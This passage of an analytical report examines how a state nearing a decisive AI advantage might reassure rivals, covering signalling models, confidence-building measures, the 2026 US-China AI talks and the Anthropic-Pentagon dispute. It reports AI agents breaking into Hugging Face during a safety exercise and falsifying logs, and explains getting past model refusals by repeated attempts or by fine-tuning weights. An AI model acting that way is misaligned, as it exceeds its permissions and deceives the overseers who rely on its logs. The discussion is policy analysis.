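Sunk or installment costs leave the temptation at 100, however large they are. These signals could still help if they revealed the leader's type, but only if a restrained leader were willing to send them and an aggressive one were not. A restrained leader would give up as much as 20 to avoid a war in which it would lose 20, while an aggressive leader would give up as much as 120, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to gain 100 by dominating. An aggressive leader will therefore copy any signal that a restrained leader is willing to send.

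A state can show that it means a threat by taking risks that a bluffing state would be less willing to take, such as mobilising its troops. This works less well for promises of restraint, because the state with the worst intentions has the most to gain from being trusted, and so has reason to take risks to earn that trust.

Quek points out a further weakness of installment costs: the sender may be able to stop paying them, and the signal then needs some other mechanism to support it. A dominant state could cancel the payments. The failure of sunk costs may matter less in practice, because governments seem to use them rarely. *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (2024) reviewed the standard examples in the academic literature and found almost no clear-cut cases.

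Tying hands and reducible costs do not normally reveal the leader's type either. An aggressive leader will also accept a binding penalty if the alternative is a war, since the penalty costs it nothing as long as it behaves. But a large enough penalty makes its type irrelevant. An aggressive leader holds back if

$$m \ge V_D$$

With the numbers above, the penalty has to be at least 100, which is five times the cost of the war it is meant to prevent. With a penalty of 90, the aggressive leader would still gain 10 by dominating, so the rival would be no safer than before.

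Patell and Guest find one exception, in which a signal does reveal the leader's type. An aggressive leader may be so afraid of leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because the rival might catch up, that it would rather fight now than be bound. If the penalty is also at least 120 ($V_D + c$), this leader will refuse to accept it and so reveal its intentions. The result is a war, so the signal helps only when the leader turns out to be restrained.

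### Finding a large enough penalty

Breaking a public promise usually angers the people who heard it, a penalty political scientists call audience costs. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States gained from it. Other governments would be angry and could withhold trade, votes or military help, but a dominant state might no longer need these.

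Patell and Guest think dominating other countries would still have some drawbacks. Ruling a hostile world could be much less attractive than leading a prosperous one whose people admire you, and a country with powerful AI could outgrow its rivals without attacking anyone. These are sensible reasons to expect that many leaders would choose not to dominate, but they don't apply to a leader who values domination for its own sake. Patell and Guest conclude that the remaining drawbacks are probably too small to make a pledge credible by themselves.

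They call the underlying difficulty the power shift problem. A penalty has to work even after the leader has become far stronger and richer than it was when it accepted the penalty. At the 30 percent annual growth in the earlier example, a forfeit worth a tenth of the leader's annual output would be worth less than 1 percent of its annual output ten years later. The leader's past behaviour also becomes a poorer guide to its future behaviour, because the constraints it acted under have disappeared.

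Involving more people in the decision could increase domestic opposition to breaking a promise. Patell and Guest suggest a law that would make the president consult Congress before using force against a foreign state, which would give opponents a set opportunity to object. The law's effect would depend heavily on its wording. The War Powers Consultation Act, a 2014 bill that never passed, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. It might not have covered a disarming strike with AI-designed weapons, which could take a few hours and involve no soldiers in combat. Presidents can also restrict notice of covert action to a small group of congressional leaders in "extraordinary circumstances". Congress could close both gaps, but even then the law would bind the president only as long as Congress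 disapproved of domination.

### Promises and changes of leader

A penalty that would hold back today's leaders may not hold back their successors. Governments change, and people who come within reach of overwhelming power may discover that they want to use it. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. Let $p$ be the probability that a restrained leader has become aggressive by the time the advantage arrives. If the rival waits, it expects to lose $pV_B$. If it fights, it loses $c$. It therefore stays peaceful only if

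$$p \le \frac{c}{V_B}$$

If $c$ is 20 and $V_B$ is 100, the rival can tolerate a probability of up to 0.2. At 0.1, it expects to lose 10 by waiting, which is better than losing 20 in a war. At 0.3, it expects to lose 30 by waiting, so it attacks even if it fully believes the present leader is sincere.

The formula depends on an assumption that Patell and Guest don't state, which is that $p$ is the probability of a new leader who values domination at more than the penalty, $m$. The penalty would still deter a leader who valued domination at $m$ or less, however aggressive that leader was. If $m$ is 100 and a successor values domination at 150, the successor accepts the penalty and is still 50 better off. A larger penalty therefore restrains the current leader and also reduces the number of possible successors who would be willing to accept it.

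The probability also grows with time. If each American presidential election had a 5 percent chance of producing such a leader, the chance that at least one had come to power would be about 19 percent after four elections and about 23 percent after five, which is over the limit in the example. A promise about an advantage that lasts indefinitely has to hold through every election. Patell and Guest's best answer is that the rival may expect to catch up, in which case the promise has to hold only until then.

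The problem already affects ordinary American commitments. In an interview with Maben (2026), *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*, the political scientist said that other countries now know a president like Donald Trump can return to office. This worry, he said, could prevent the trust needed to build long-term institutions even after a more cooperative president takes over. Ikenberry thinks Congress would have to reduce presidents' ability to govern by executive order before credibility could be restored. These doubts concern trade and alliances, where a broken promise is painful but usually survivable. A rival would presumably have to be more cautious about a promise on which its survival depended.

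### A rival that is unsure whether the advantage will arrive

In the model, the rival knows that the leader will get a DSA, but real governments would be much less certain. Patell and Guest argue that a rival may doubt whether a DSA is possible at all, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether the United States would use it to trample others.

A simple extension shows how much this could matter. It is an illustration and does not come from Patell and Guest's paper. Let $q$ be the probability that the advantage ever arrives. The rival waits if

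$$q \, p \, V_B \le c$$

If $q$ is 0.3 and $p$ is 0.5, the rival expects to lose 15 by waiting, less than the 20 it would lose in a war. The rival can therefore prefer peace even if it thinks there is a 50% chance that the leader would turn on it. If it were certain that the advantage was coming, its expected loss with the same distrust would be 50, and it would attack.

This protection may not last, because $q$ can rise without any change in the leader's intentions. Evidence such as METR's finding that AI research is speeding up might raise it. If $p$ stays at 0.5, the rival attacks once $q$ passes 0.4. If $q$ reached 0.8, the rival would stay peaceful only if the leader became trustworthy enough to bring $p$ down to 0.25 or less.

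The rival's decision also depends on whether a preventive attack would work. The model assumes that it always does. If an attack stopped the leader only half the time, the rival would tolerate a combined risk ($q$ times $p$) of 0.4 rather than 0.2. An attack would be less likely to succeed, and so less attractive, if researchers worked in hidden or well-defended facilities or if allies could carry on the work.

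The type of attack matters even more. A nuclear war might be almost as bad for the rival as domination. If $c$ were 90, the rival would wait unless it thought domination was at least 90 percent likely. For hacking into data centres, $c$ might be only 2, so the rival would act on any risk above 2 percent. Enough trust to prevent a nuclear war could therefore be far too little to prevent sabotage, and sabotage might escalate. Sabotage is probably the more realistic danger, since a government does not have to be desperate to try it.

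### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest historical test is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. In 1946, under the Baruch Plan, it offered to put atomic energy under an international authority and eventually give up its bombs. The Soviet Union would have had to accept inspections and forgo bombs of its own while the United States still had some. The Soviet Union proposed instead that the United States destroy its weapons before controls were in place. Each government wanted the other to take the risk of going first, and the talks failed.

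The Soviet Union did not believe the American promise, but it did not start a preventive war either. The extended model suggests why. The Soviet Union had just lost more than 20 million people, so $c$ was very high. The United States had only about 9 bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, too few to be sure of defeating such a large country. Soviet scientists, helped by spies, were also working to end the monopoly. Even if Stalin had put the chance of American aggression at 0.8, a 0.1 chance that the monopoly would become decisive would have made the expected loss only 8.

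American restraint in those years is also weak evidence that promises work, since even an aggressive government might have avoided such a costly war. The Soviet Union eventually protected itself by building an atomic bomb.

Patell and Guest cite a later precedent for restraint, when the United States at some points in the Cold War designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war. By then, however, the Soviet Union could retaliate, so American leaders had an obvious interest in not provoking it.

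### Why victors sometimes bind themselves

A country that wins a great war can suddenly become much stronger than other countries, and some victors have used that position with restraint. *After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000) compares the settlements that followed the wars ending in 1815, 1918 and 1945. A victor can dominate weaker states, abandon them, or build a lasting order that they accept. To build such an order, it has to convince them that it will neither dominate nor abandon them, which it does by joining institutions that limit its own freedom of action. Between 1944 and 1951, the United States led the creation of the United Nations, the Bretton Woods financial institutions, NATO and several alliances in Asia.

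Ikenberry argues that victors give up some short-term gains mostly out of self-interest, because in return other states accept rules that will favour the victor for a long time. He also argues that this bargain is more likely after a more lopsided victory, because the victor has more to offer and the weaker states have more to fear. This is nearly the opposite of Patell and Guest's result, in which a greater gain from domination requires a greater penalty.

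Both can be right, because they describe different kinds of advantage. Rules that favour the victor for decades are most valuable to a state that expects its lead to shrink or needs willing partners, as the United States needed allies against the Soviet Union soon after 1945. A state with a DSA could by definition keep its position indefinitely, so it would have much less need to protect itself against decline. Ikenberry's history therefore gives more reason for hope when a state is ahead in AI but not yet dominant, or when its leaders doubt that dominance would last.

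Ikenberry also thinks democracies make more credible promises. In 1815, Britain was dealing with autocracies, and Tsar Alexander's highly personal foreign policy made a general security guarantee hard to rely on. After 1945, foreign governments could see how the United States made decisions and could argue their case in Washington. Such openness helps with the type shift problem, since other countries have a better chance of noticing a turn to aggression before it is complete. They could expect less warning if the dominant state were China. But a warning protects them only if they can still act on it.

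The end of the Cold War is a more encouraging case than 1945. The Soviet Union was losing power quickly, which is when Fearon and Powell would expect a preventive war, yet it let a united Germany stay in NATO without going to war. Ikenberry argues that this was partly because Western institutions made the stronger side less likely to exploit Soviet weakness. But the Soviet Union also still had thousands of nuclear warheads, so although it was giving up an empire, its survival did not depend on Western promises. $V_B$ was therefore far smaller than it would be for a country facing a DSA.

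Other scholars doubt that institutions restrained the United States much even then. *The Problem of International Order Revisited* (Schweller 2001) praises *After Victory* but is sceptical that bodies such as NATO and the World Trade Organization effectively limit a hegemon's power. Recent events lend this criticism some support. Ikenberry told Maben in February 2026 that a collapse of the postwar order had become more likely, and that the American government was trying to dismantle it. He still expects the institutions to survive, partly because the United States cannot formally leave NATO without an act of Congress. But a president can greatly weaken the alliance without one, and the United States has begun to loosen its ties while it is still far from dominant.

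### Which countries a leader has reason to reassure

Patell and Guest base their case for restraint on its benefit to the United States, a lower risk of preventive war, rather than on the interests of the countries that would be spared. This makes the policy easier to defend in Washington but limits whom it protects.

The model uses one number, $c$, for the harm war would do to each side, but the harm to the rival is why the rival is patient, and the harm to the leader is why the leader agrees to bind itself. China or Russia could do enormous harm to the United States, while Bolivia or Kenya could do almost none. If a country cannot hurt the leader, an aggressive leader loses nothing by refusing to bind itself and keeps its chance to gain 100. A restrained leader would do the country no harm, but it has no strategic reason to take on the trouble and expense of setting up a penalty.

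Most middle powers are closer to Kenya's position than to China's. Japan and Canada could not plausibly threaten a preventive war against the United States, and as allies they would not want to. They may have other things the leader needs, but those give it a different reason to treat them well. To get the kind of reassurance the model describes, countries would do best to acquire some means of hurting the leader, such as nuclear weapons or a capacity for sabotage. A policy that protected only countries able to hurt the leader could therefore encourage others to acquire that ability.

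The leader could easily word its pledge to China so that it covered every country, but the penalty for breaking it might not protect them all. If the leader then mistreated a small country such as Bolivia, someone else would have to impose the penalty on Bolivia's behalf. If China could impose it only once, it would have little reason to do so for another country, because it would lose its own protection.

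## Confidence-building measures

A promise not to dominate other countries needs an enormous penalty behind it. Governments have had more success with the smaller task of making war less likely to start through fear or error. Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are steps between states, such as notifications, hotlines and inspections, that reduce fear and misreading without cutting forces. They give each side more information about what the other is doing.

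Confidence-building measures (CBMs) differ from arms control, verification and security assurances. For example, a treaty that limits each side to 20,000 tanks is arms control, and counting the tanks to check compliance is verification. A pledge never to send the tanks across the border is a security assurance. Telling the neighbour six weeks ahead that 300 tanks will take part in an exercise is a CBM. Inspections can be either verification or a CBM, depending on whether the inspectors are checking a limit or only observing.

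Confidence-building measures work best when neither side wants a war but each suspects that the other might. They help much less with the commitment problem, which remains even when a rival fully understands the leading state's present intentions.

### The hotline and the Stockholm agreement

The best-known confidence-building measure is the direct line between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments agreed to set up in June 1963 in response to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. During the crisis, American officials took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The line carried typed text instead of speech, which gave leaders time to think and translators time to get the wording right.

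The hotline between Washington and Moscow had its first major test in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, the US Navy sent aircraft towards it, and President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that they were going to help the ship. Soviet forces could see the aircraft but did not know their purpose until Johnson explained it, and they could then check his explanation by watching where the aircraft went.

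The Stockholm agreement of September 1986, between 35 states in Europe and North America, dealt with a different danger. A large military exercise looks much like preparation for an invasion, and an attacker can use one as cover. The agreement therefore set rules that became stricter as exercises got bigger:

| Size of exercise | What the state had to do |
|---|---|
| 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Notify the other states 42 days ahead |
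| 17,000 troops | Invite observers from the other states |
| More than 40,000 troops | List it in a calendar by 15 November of the year before, or not hold it |
| More than 75,000 troops | Announce it by 15 November two years before, or not hold it |

A worried country could also demand an inspection. The host had to admit the inspectors within 36 hours, but did not have to accept more than three inspections a year. In August 1987 American inspectors used this right to watch a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

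These rules made preparations for an attack easier to recognise, though they could not stop one. Suppose that one in a thousand large troop gatherings is the start of an attack, and that states announce 99 percent of their peaceful exercises but only half of the gatherings they intend as attacks. An unannounced gathering then has nearly a 5 percent chance of being the start of an attack, compared with about 0.05 percent for an announced one. Neighbours can therefore worry less about announced exercises and react early to the few unannounced gatherings.

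With a threshold, a state also knows how much it can do without telling anyone. In 2017 Russia and Belarus declared that 12,700 soldiers would take part in their Zapad exercise, just below the 13,000 at which the Vienna Document, the successor to the Stockholm agreement, required them to invite observers. Several Western governments thought the true number was far higher. In February 2022 Ukraine used the same document to ask Russia to explain the troops massing on its border. Russia did not answer and invaded later that month. Ukraine had received a clear warning through the procedure, but it still needed an army to act on that warning.

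Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre describe similarly mixed results in other cases in *AI and International Stability* (2021), an early paper on CBMs for military AI published by the think tank CNAS. The United States and China signed agreements on air and naval encounters in 1998 and 2014, yet incidents continued. China and India fought on their Himalayan border in 2020 despite several CBMs, but both sides mostly kept to earlier agreements not to use firearms, which probably limited the number of deaths. In cyberspace, where the major powers have no clear shared interest, CBMs have achieved little.

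The paper's most relevant case for a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is much older and concerns naval warfare. For centuries, European navies had rules about when a warship could attack a merchant ship and how it had to treat the crew. A submarine could follow these rules only by surfacing, which exposed it to attack. In the First World War, the rules gave way to unrestricted submarine warfare because states with the new weapon had too much to lose by keeping them. A DSA could have the same effect on any rule that states agree on before one of them gains it.

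### CBMs for AI

Horowitz and Scharre focused mostly on weapons. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The paper came out of a workshop held by OpenAI and a research group at Berkeley. Private companies build most of these models, so companies could carry out many of the measures themselves.

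| Measure | Proposed by | Fear it reduces | Whom it reassures | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for encounters between autonomous ships or aircraft | Horowitz and Scharre | A machine's mistake starts a fight | Countries with rival claims to the same waters | A state relies on the rules and the other side breaks them |
| Common testing standards for military AI | Horowitz and Scharre | A rival rushes out an unreliable weapon | Rivals and their neighbours | The rival's weapons become more effective |
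| System cards, which describe a model's uses, limits and test results | Shoker and colleagues | A model has dangerous abilities that outsiders don't know about | Governments without access to the model | A misleading card makes them too relaxed |
| Sharing reports of AI incidents | Shoker and colleagues | A government mistakes an accident for an attack | Countries that an accident might affect | Reports expose secrets and weak points |
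| Hotlines for AI crises | Shoker and colleagues | A crisis escalates before leaders can talk | Mostly nuclear-armed rivals | A third power exploits the talks between the other two |

A government could mistake a machine's error for a deliberate act. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after its Aegis combat system had first identified the airliner as a military aircraft. Shoker and colleagues report that the commander of a nearby American ship had recognised it as civilian, but trusted the Aegis system more than his own judgement and said nothing. If an AI system caused a similar disaster today, the victim's government would have to decide quickly whether anyone had intended it.

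AI is much harder for outsiders to observe than an army. An essay in Lawfare points out that lying is easier when a technology offers little evidence of planned wrongdoing. Horowitz and Scharre avoid part of this problem by proposing rules about behaviour. Other navies can see whether a drone ship keeps its distance, even if they cannot read its code. But a rival that fears a decisive strategic advantage mainly worries about research inside laboratories and data centres, which it cannot watch from a distance as it can a ship.

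The highest-stakes proposal is an agreement among nuclear powers that only humans may decide to launch nuclear weapons. It would reduce everyone's fear of a war caused by a software error, but it could leave the weaker side less secure. A state that expects a first strike to kill its leaders may want a system that retaliates without them, and the Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automatic one called Perimeter. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a state without such a system might be quicker to fire on an uncertain warning. The leading state would give up little by signing, because it has less reason to fear a disarming strike.

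*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, argues that countries are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces when they are confident in their second strike. This suggests building that confidence first, since a rival will find it easier to give up automatic retaliation if it is sure that its submarines are safe.

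### A pledge not to attack AI programmes

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes to stop the other's progress. The United States could make this official doctrine and be open about its military posture. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, and sees the pledge as a base for further confidence-building measures. The two governments could also work together on dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

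While the race is close, the pledge against sabotage would reassure both sides. As one side pulls ahead, the pledge would mainly benefit the leader, by protecting its programme when the rival was most tempted to attack it. The rival would need protection later, when the dominant state might want to shut down every other AI programme. By keeping the pledge, the rival would give up its best chance to stop the leader and would then have to rely on the leader's word.

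This is a serious weakness, but it does not make the pledge worthless. Sabotage could escalate into a war that both sides would lose, and a rival that doubts anyone will ever gain a decisive strategic advantage gives up less by agreeing to the pledge. The exchange would be fairer if the leader also gave the rival something early, such as regular information about its military uses of AI. The pledge would also have to cover data centres in other countries, because otherwise an American ally that hosted American chips could become the easiest target.

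### Appointments, oversight and war powers

A leading state can also try to reassure others by changing how it governs itself. Patell and Guest suggest several such changes for the United States, mainly to reassure nuclear-armed rivals.

The easiest confidence-building measure is steady diplomacy. If American officials keep emphasising the same peaceful goals for years, a rival learns something about what they want and is more likely to notice when a new government wants something else. The officials also learn whether their reassurances are working and whether the rival is considering an attack. But an aggressive government can say the same things in private talks just as easily as a restrained one. And once contact is regular, a sudden silence would look ominous even if its cause was trivial.

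A president could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, particularly to the posts that oversee secret weapons. This would reduce the fear that the people in charge want to use an advantage against other countries, but only among governments that knew the officials' records and believed these officials would behave the same way with far more power. It could also backfire if rivals saw an official's routine departure as a change of policy.

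The weapons most worrying to rivals would probably be in Special Access Programs, which protect the Pentagon's most secret work. Some of these programmes are "waived", which lets the defence secretary leave information about them out of reports to Congress and tell only a few senior members and staff of the relevant committees. Patell and Guest suggest ending this status for weapons developed with AI. The Pentagon could also declare that it would use such weapons only in response to aggression, and send the senior policy official who helps oversee the programmes to talks with other governments.

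These reforms would reduce the fear that a small group was secretly preparing a disarming strike. But writing special rules for AI-designed weapons also suggests that the government expects to have some. For example, the reforms might cut a rival's estimate of the chance that the United States would misuse a DSA from 50 to 30 percent, but raise its estimate of the chance that the United States would get one from 30 to 60 percent. The combined risk would then rise from 15 to 18 percent, and the rival would be more frightened than before. Patell and Guest think that the benefits probably outweigh this danger, because new oversight rules are only weak evidence that a DSA is coming. That seems right for rules that Congress passes long before any such weapon exists, but a sudden change late in the race would be far more alarming.

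War-powers reform addresses the fear that a president could decide alone to strike another country. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who starts hostilities without authorisation must report to Congress within 48 hours and end them within 60 days. Presidents have found ways around these limits. In 2011 the American government argued that its air strikes in Libya did not count as "hostilities", and in 2018 that strikes in Syria did not amount to war in the constitutional sense. The Trump administration held that it did not need Congress's approval to bomb Iran's nuclear programme in 2025. It justified those strikes partly as the defence of another country, and Patell and Guest note that a president could use the same argument to justify trampling another country.

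A disarming strike could be over before the first report to Congress was due, so a reform would have to involve Congress before a strike or covert action began. A president could also order the armed forces never to strike first, although a successor could withdraw the order. These measures also risk revealing too much. Patell and Guest warn that if the Pentagon rewrote its directive on autonomous weapons, other countries might conclude that it knew something new about AI and speed up their own programmes.

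### Evidence on assurances

Political scientists have tested whether people believe assurances. In a typical survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a fictional dispute and compare their reactions. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) studied assurances that accompany threats, where the target has to believe that giving in will spare it. Patell and Guest cite that study's finding that a reputation for restraint makes reassurance more credible. They also cite Takei (2025), who concluded from a survey experiment that audience costs can make assurances credible.

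Takei's result is some evidence against Patell and Guest's doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Both experiments make it more plausible that a record of restraint is worth having. But the respondents were answering questions about a fictional dispute and risked nothing if they trusted the wrong government, and the power shift problem weakens any reputation a state earned before it became dominant.

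The Budapest Memorandum was a test with much higher stakes. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to give them up, and in return Russia, the United States and Britain pledged in December 1994 to respect Ukraine's independence and borders, and not to use force or economic coercion against it. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

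Under the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, Ukraine gave up its warheads within two years, but the pledges it received in return had to hold indefinitely, and there was no penalty for breaking them. American negotiators had insisted on the word "assurances" instead of "guarantees" to avoid a duty to defend Ukraine. If anyone threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, the signatories were to seek help from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. They also had to consult each other if a dispute arose, but when Ukraine asked for consultations in March 2014, Russia refused. Boris Yeltsin had signed the memorandum for Russia, and his successor, Vladimir Putin, broke it.

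Keeping the warheads might not have saved Ukraine, which would have needed time and money to gain full control of them and would have faced intense foreign pressure. Russia never had a DSA, however. Ukraine could fight back, other countries sent it weapons, and it kept its independence, though with terrible losses. A country that gave up its AI programme or its means of sabotage in return for similar assurances from a dominant state could not count on being able to defend itself if that state broke them.

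### The talks of 2026

By December 2026 the United States and China had begun talks about AI and agreed to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither had accepted limits on its AI development. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to hold formal talks (South China Morning Post, 2026), and the two presidents announced a relationship of "strategic stability". *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts and finds that they meant different things by the term.

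At a second summit, in Washington in September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for AI. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would trigger a warning or what information the two sides would share.

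In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that for such a channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. A likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers abroad. VOA mentions a recent case in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. If something similar hit a Chinese hospital or power grid, a quick and honest American warning could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding.

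A hotline for AI would also work only if the other side answered. In February 2023, when a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the American defence secretary. Shoker and colleagues describe several possible explanations, including that Chinese officers see such channels as a disadvantage and fear being blamed for a mistake. An AI hotline could have the same problem.

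In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the new US-China dialogue on AI had begun and that the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported. He added that the agreement had nothing to do with the two countries' competition over AI. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese state media report, gave Xi's position in more general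 terms, saying he called for the two countries to always keep AI under human control.

The agreement on human involvement makes an accidental war less likely, but it hardly restrains a dominant state, because a human could order a disarming strike. Trump, Xi and Putin also declared in Shenzhen that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). But a nuclear war is unwinnable only while each side can retaliate. If one of them gained a decisive strategic advantage, it could win such a war, and the best reason never to fight one would be gone.

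All of these talks leave out the middle powers and poorer countries. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain plans to pursue it as president of the G20 in 2027. Working through the G20 would give countries such as India, Japan and Brazil a say, while most poorer countries would have to rely on the African Union's seat or on larger neighbours. The compact is only a proposal for now, and disclosure would not protect its members from a state that openly intended to coerce them.

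### CBMs after one state becomes dominant

Most confidence-building measures would lose their value to lagging countries once one state became dominant. The hotline and notices might still provide earlier warning, but that would not help a country that could neither defend itself nor retaliate. Mazarr's pledge would depend entirely on the dominant state's goodwill, and an official who offered reassurances could be out of office within a few years.

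Incident warnings and human control over weapons are more likely to survive, because a dominant state would still want to avoid accidents. An AI system that escaped its developers could harm the dominant state too, and that state might need other countries' help to find and stop the system. These measures would protect lagging countries from the dominant state's mistakes, but would not limit what it does to them deliberately.

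Laws on secret weapons and war powers could also protect other countries from some of the dominant state's policies. Legislators, judges and officers inside that state would enforce these laws, and their power does not depend on how strong other countries are. But the laws would work only while enough of those people opposed domination and the president could not use the new AI systems to get around them. Such laws would also be much harder to reproduce in China, where no independent legislature or court could stop the leadership.

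Sharing information early enough for a rival to act on it may bring the most lasting benefit. If China learned five years ahead that new sensors would be able to find its submarines, it could build decoys, move missiles or change its patrols, and those defences would remain after the talks had ended. Such openness could prevent a decisive strategic advantage from arising, which is why a state that wants one would refuse it. When reporters asked Trump in September about sharing AI with China, he said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News.

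## Technical limits and forfeitable collateral

A leading state could also restrict its own future actions before it becomes dominant. It could make a harmful action impossible or nearly so, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. Or it could hand over something valuable that it would lose if it broke its word. Neither method relies on the character of the next president, but a dominant state might be able to replace or overpower the chips, weapons or foreign custodians that these methods depend on.

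### AI systems that cannot or will not help

A guarantee about AI can cover what the systems are able to do or what they will do. The leading state could build systems that cannot design new weapons or break into military networks, or systems that have these skills but refuse to use them against other countries, even when their own government asks.

Leaving dangerous skills out of an AI system is difficult because they come with general ability. A system that is excellent at physics and programming will probably also be good at missile guidance and hacking, so its developers would have to find and suppress those skills. Doing so would also make the system somewhat less useful for ordinary tasks.

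Refusal would start with the model specification, the document in which a developer sets out how its AI should behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding a clause that tells the AI to respect other countries' sovereignty, as the UN Charter already requires of governments. The American government could also monitor any removal of the clause, limit who may use versions of the AI without it, and change it only through a public process. These rules would make it awkward to drop the clause quietly, so they have some value as a signal. A foreclosure guarantee requires much more, because every American AI system would have to refuse every time.

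Current training methods cannot achieve that. Users regularly get models to do things that the developers tried to prevent. If a model refused 99.9 percent of forbidden requests, an operator who made 5,000 independent attempts would have a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A weapons project needs many successes, so refusals would slow it down, but a state with enormous computing power could make a thousand attempts at each step. It might not need to, because anyone who holds a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can remove its refusals with a little further training, and a dominant state could probably get the weights from its own companies.

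A sovereignty clause would also need an exception for self-defence, which an operator could abuse. A model asked to plan a disarming strike would have to decide whether the other country was about to attack, using only the information its operator chose to give it.

A model may not follow its specification even when no operator tries to trick it. Patell and Guest note that the usual training methods sometimes fail to produce the behaviour a developer intended. These methods may be least dependable when a model is asked to plan how to disarm a nuclear power, because that request is very different from those in ordinary training.

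### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the American government and Anthropic fought over limits of this kind. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract. After delivering a model, Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used it, alter it or shut it down.

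In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two, partly because it thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would exclude it as a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and on 3 March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

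Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results. In August, the California judge ruled one of them unlawful, finding that the government had punished the company for its criticism and had no real reason to expect sabotage. A week later, a Pentagon official said Anthropic was still designated a risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

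On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now exclude any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as open in mid-November.

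Anthropic's two limits would have done little for other countries even if the company had won its dispute with the Pentagon completely. One limit protected Americans and the other covered a type of weapon, while the Pentagon remained free to use Claude to hack foreign networks. Hegseth still accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations. A clause barring Claude from helping to subdue China would restrict the military far more. After the appeals ruling, a company could lose its Pentagon business for training such a clause into its models.

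The case is weaker evidence about limits that a government chooses for itself. A president who wanted to reassure China might welcome a sovereignty clause, since Hegseth's complaint was mainly about who makes the decision. But a government that orders a limit can later have it removed. It can also switch suppliers, as OpenAI showed by announcing its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. A lasting limit would have to bind every supplier, and no single government could have the power to remove it.

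### Chips that enforce agreed rules

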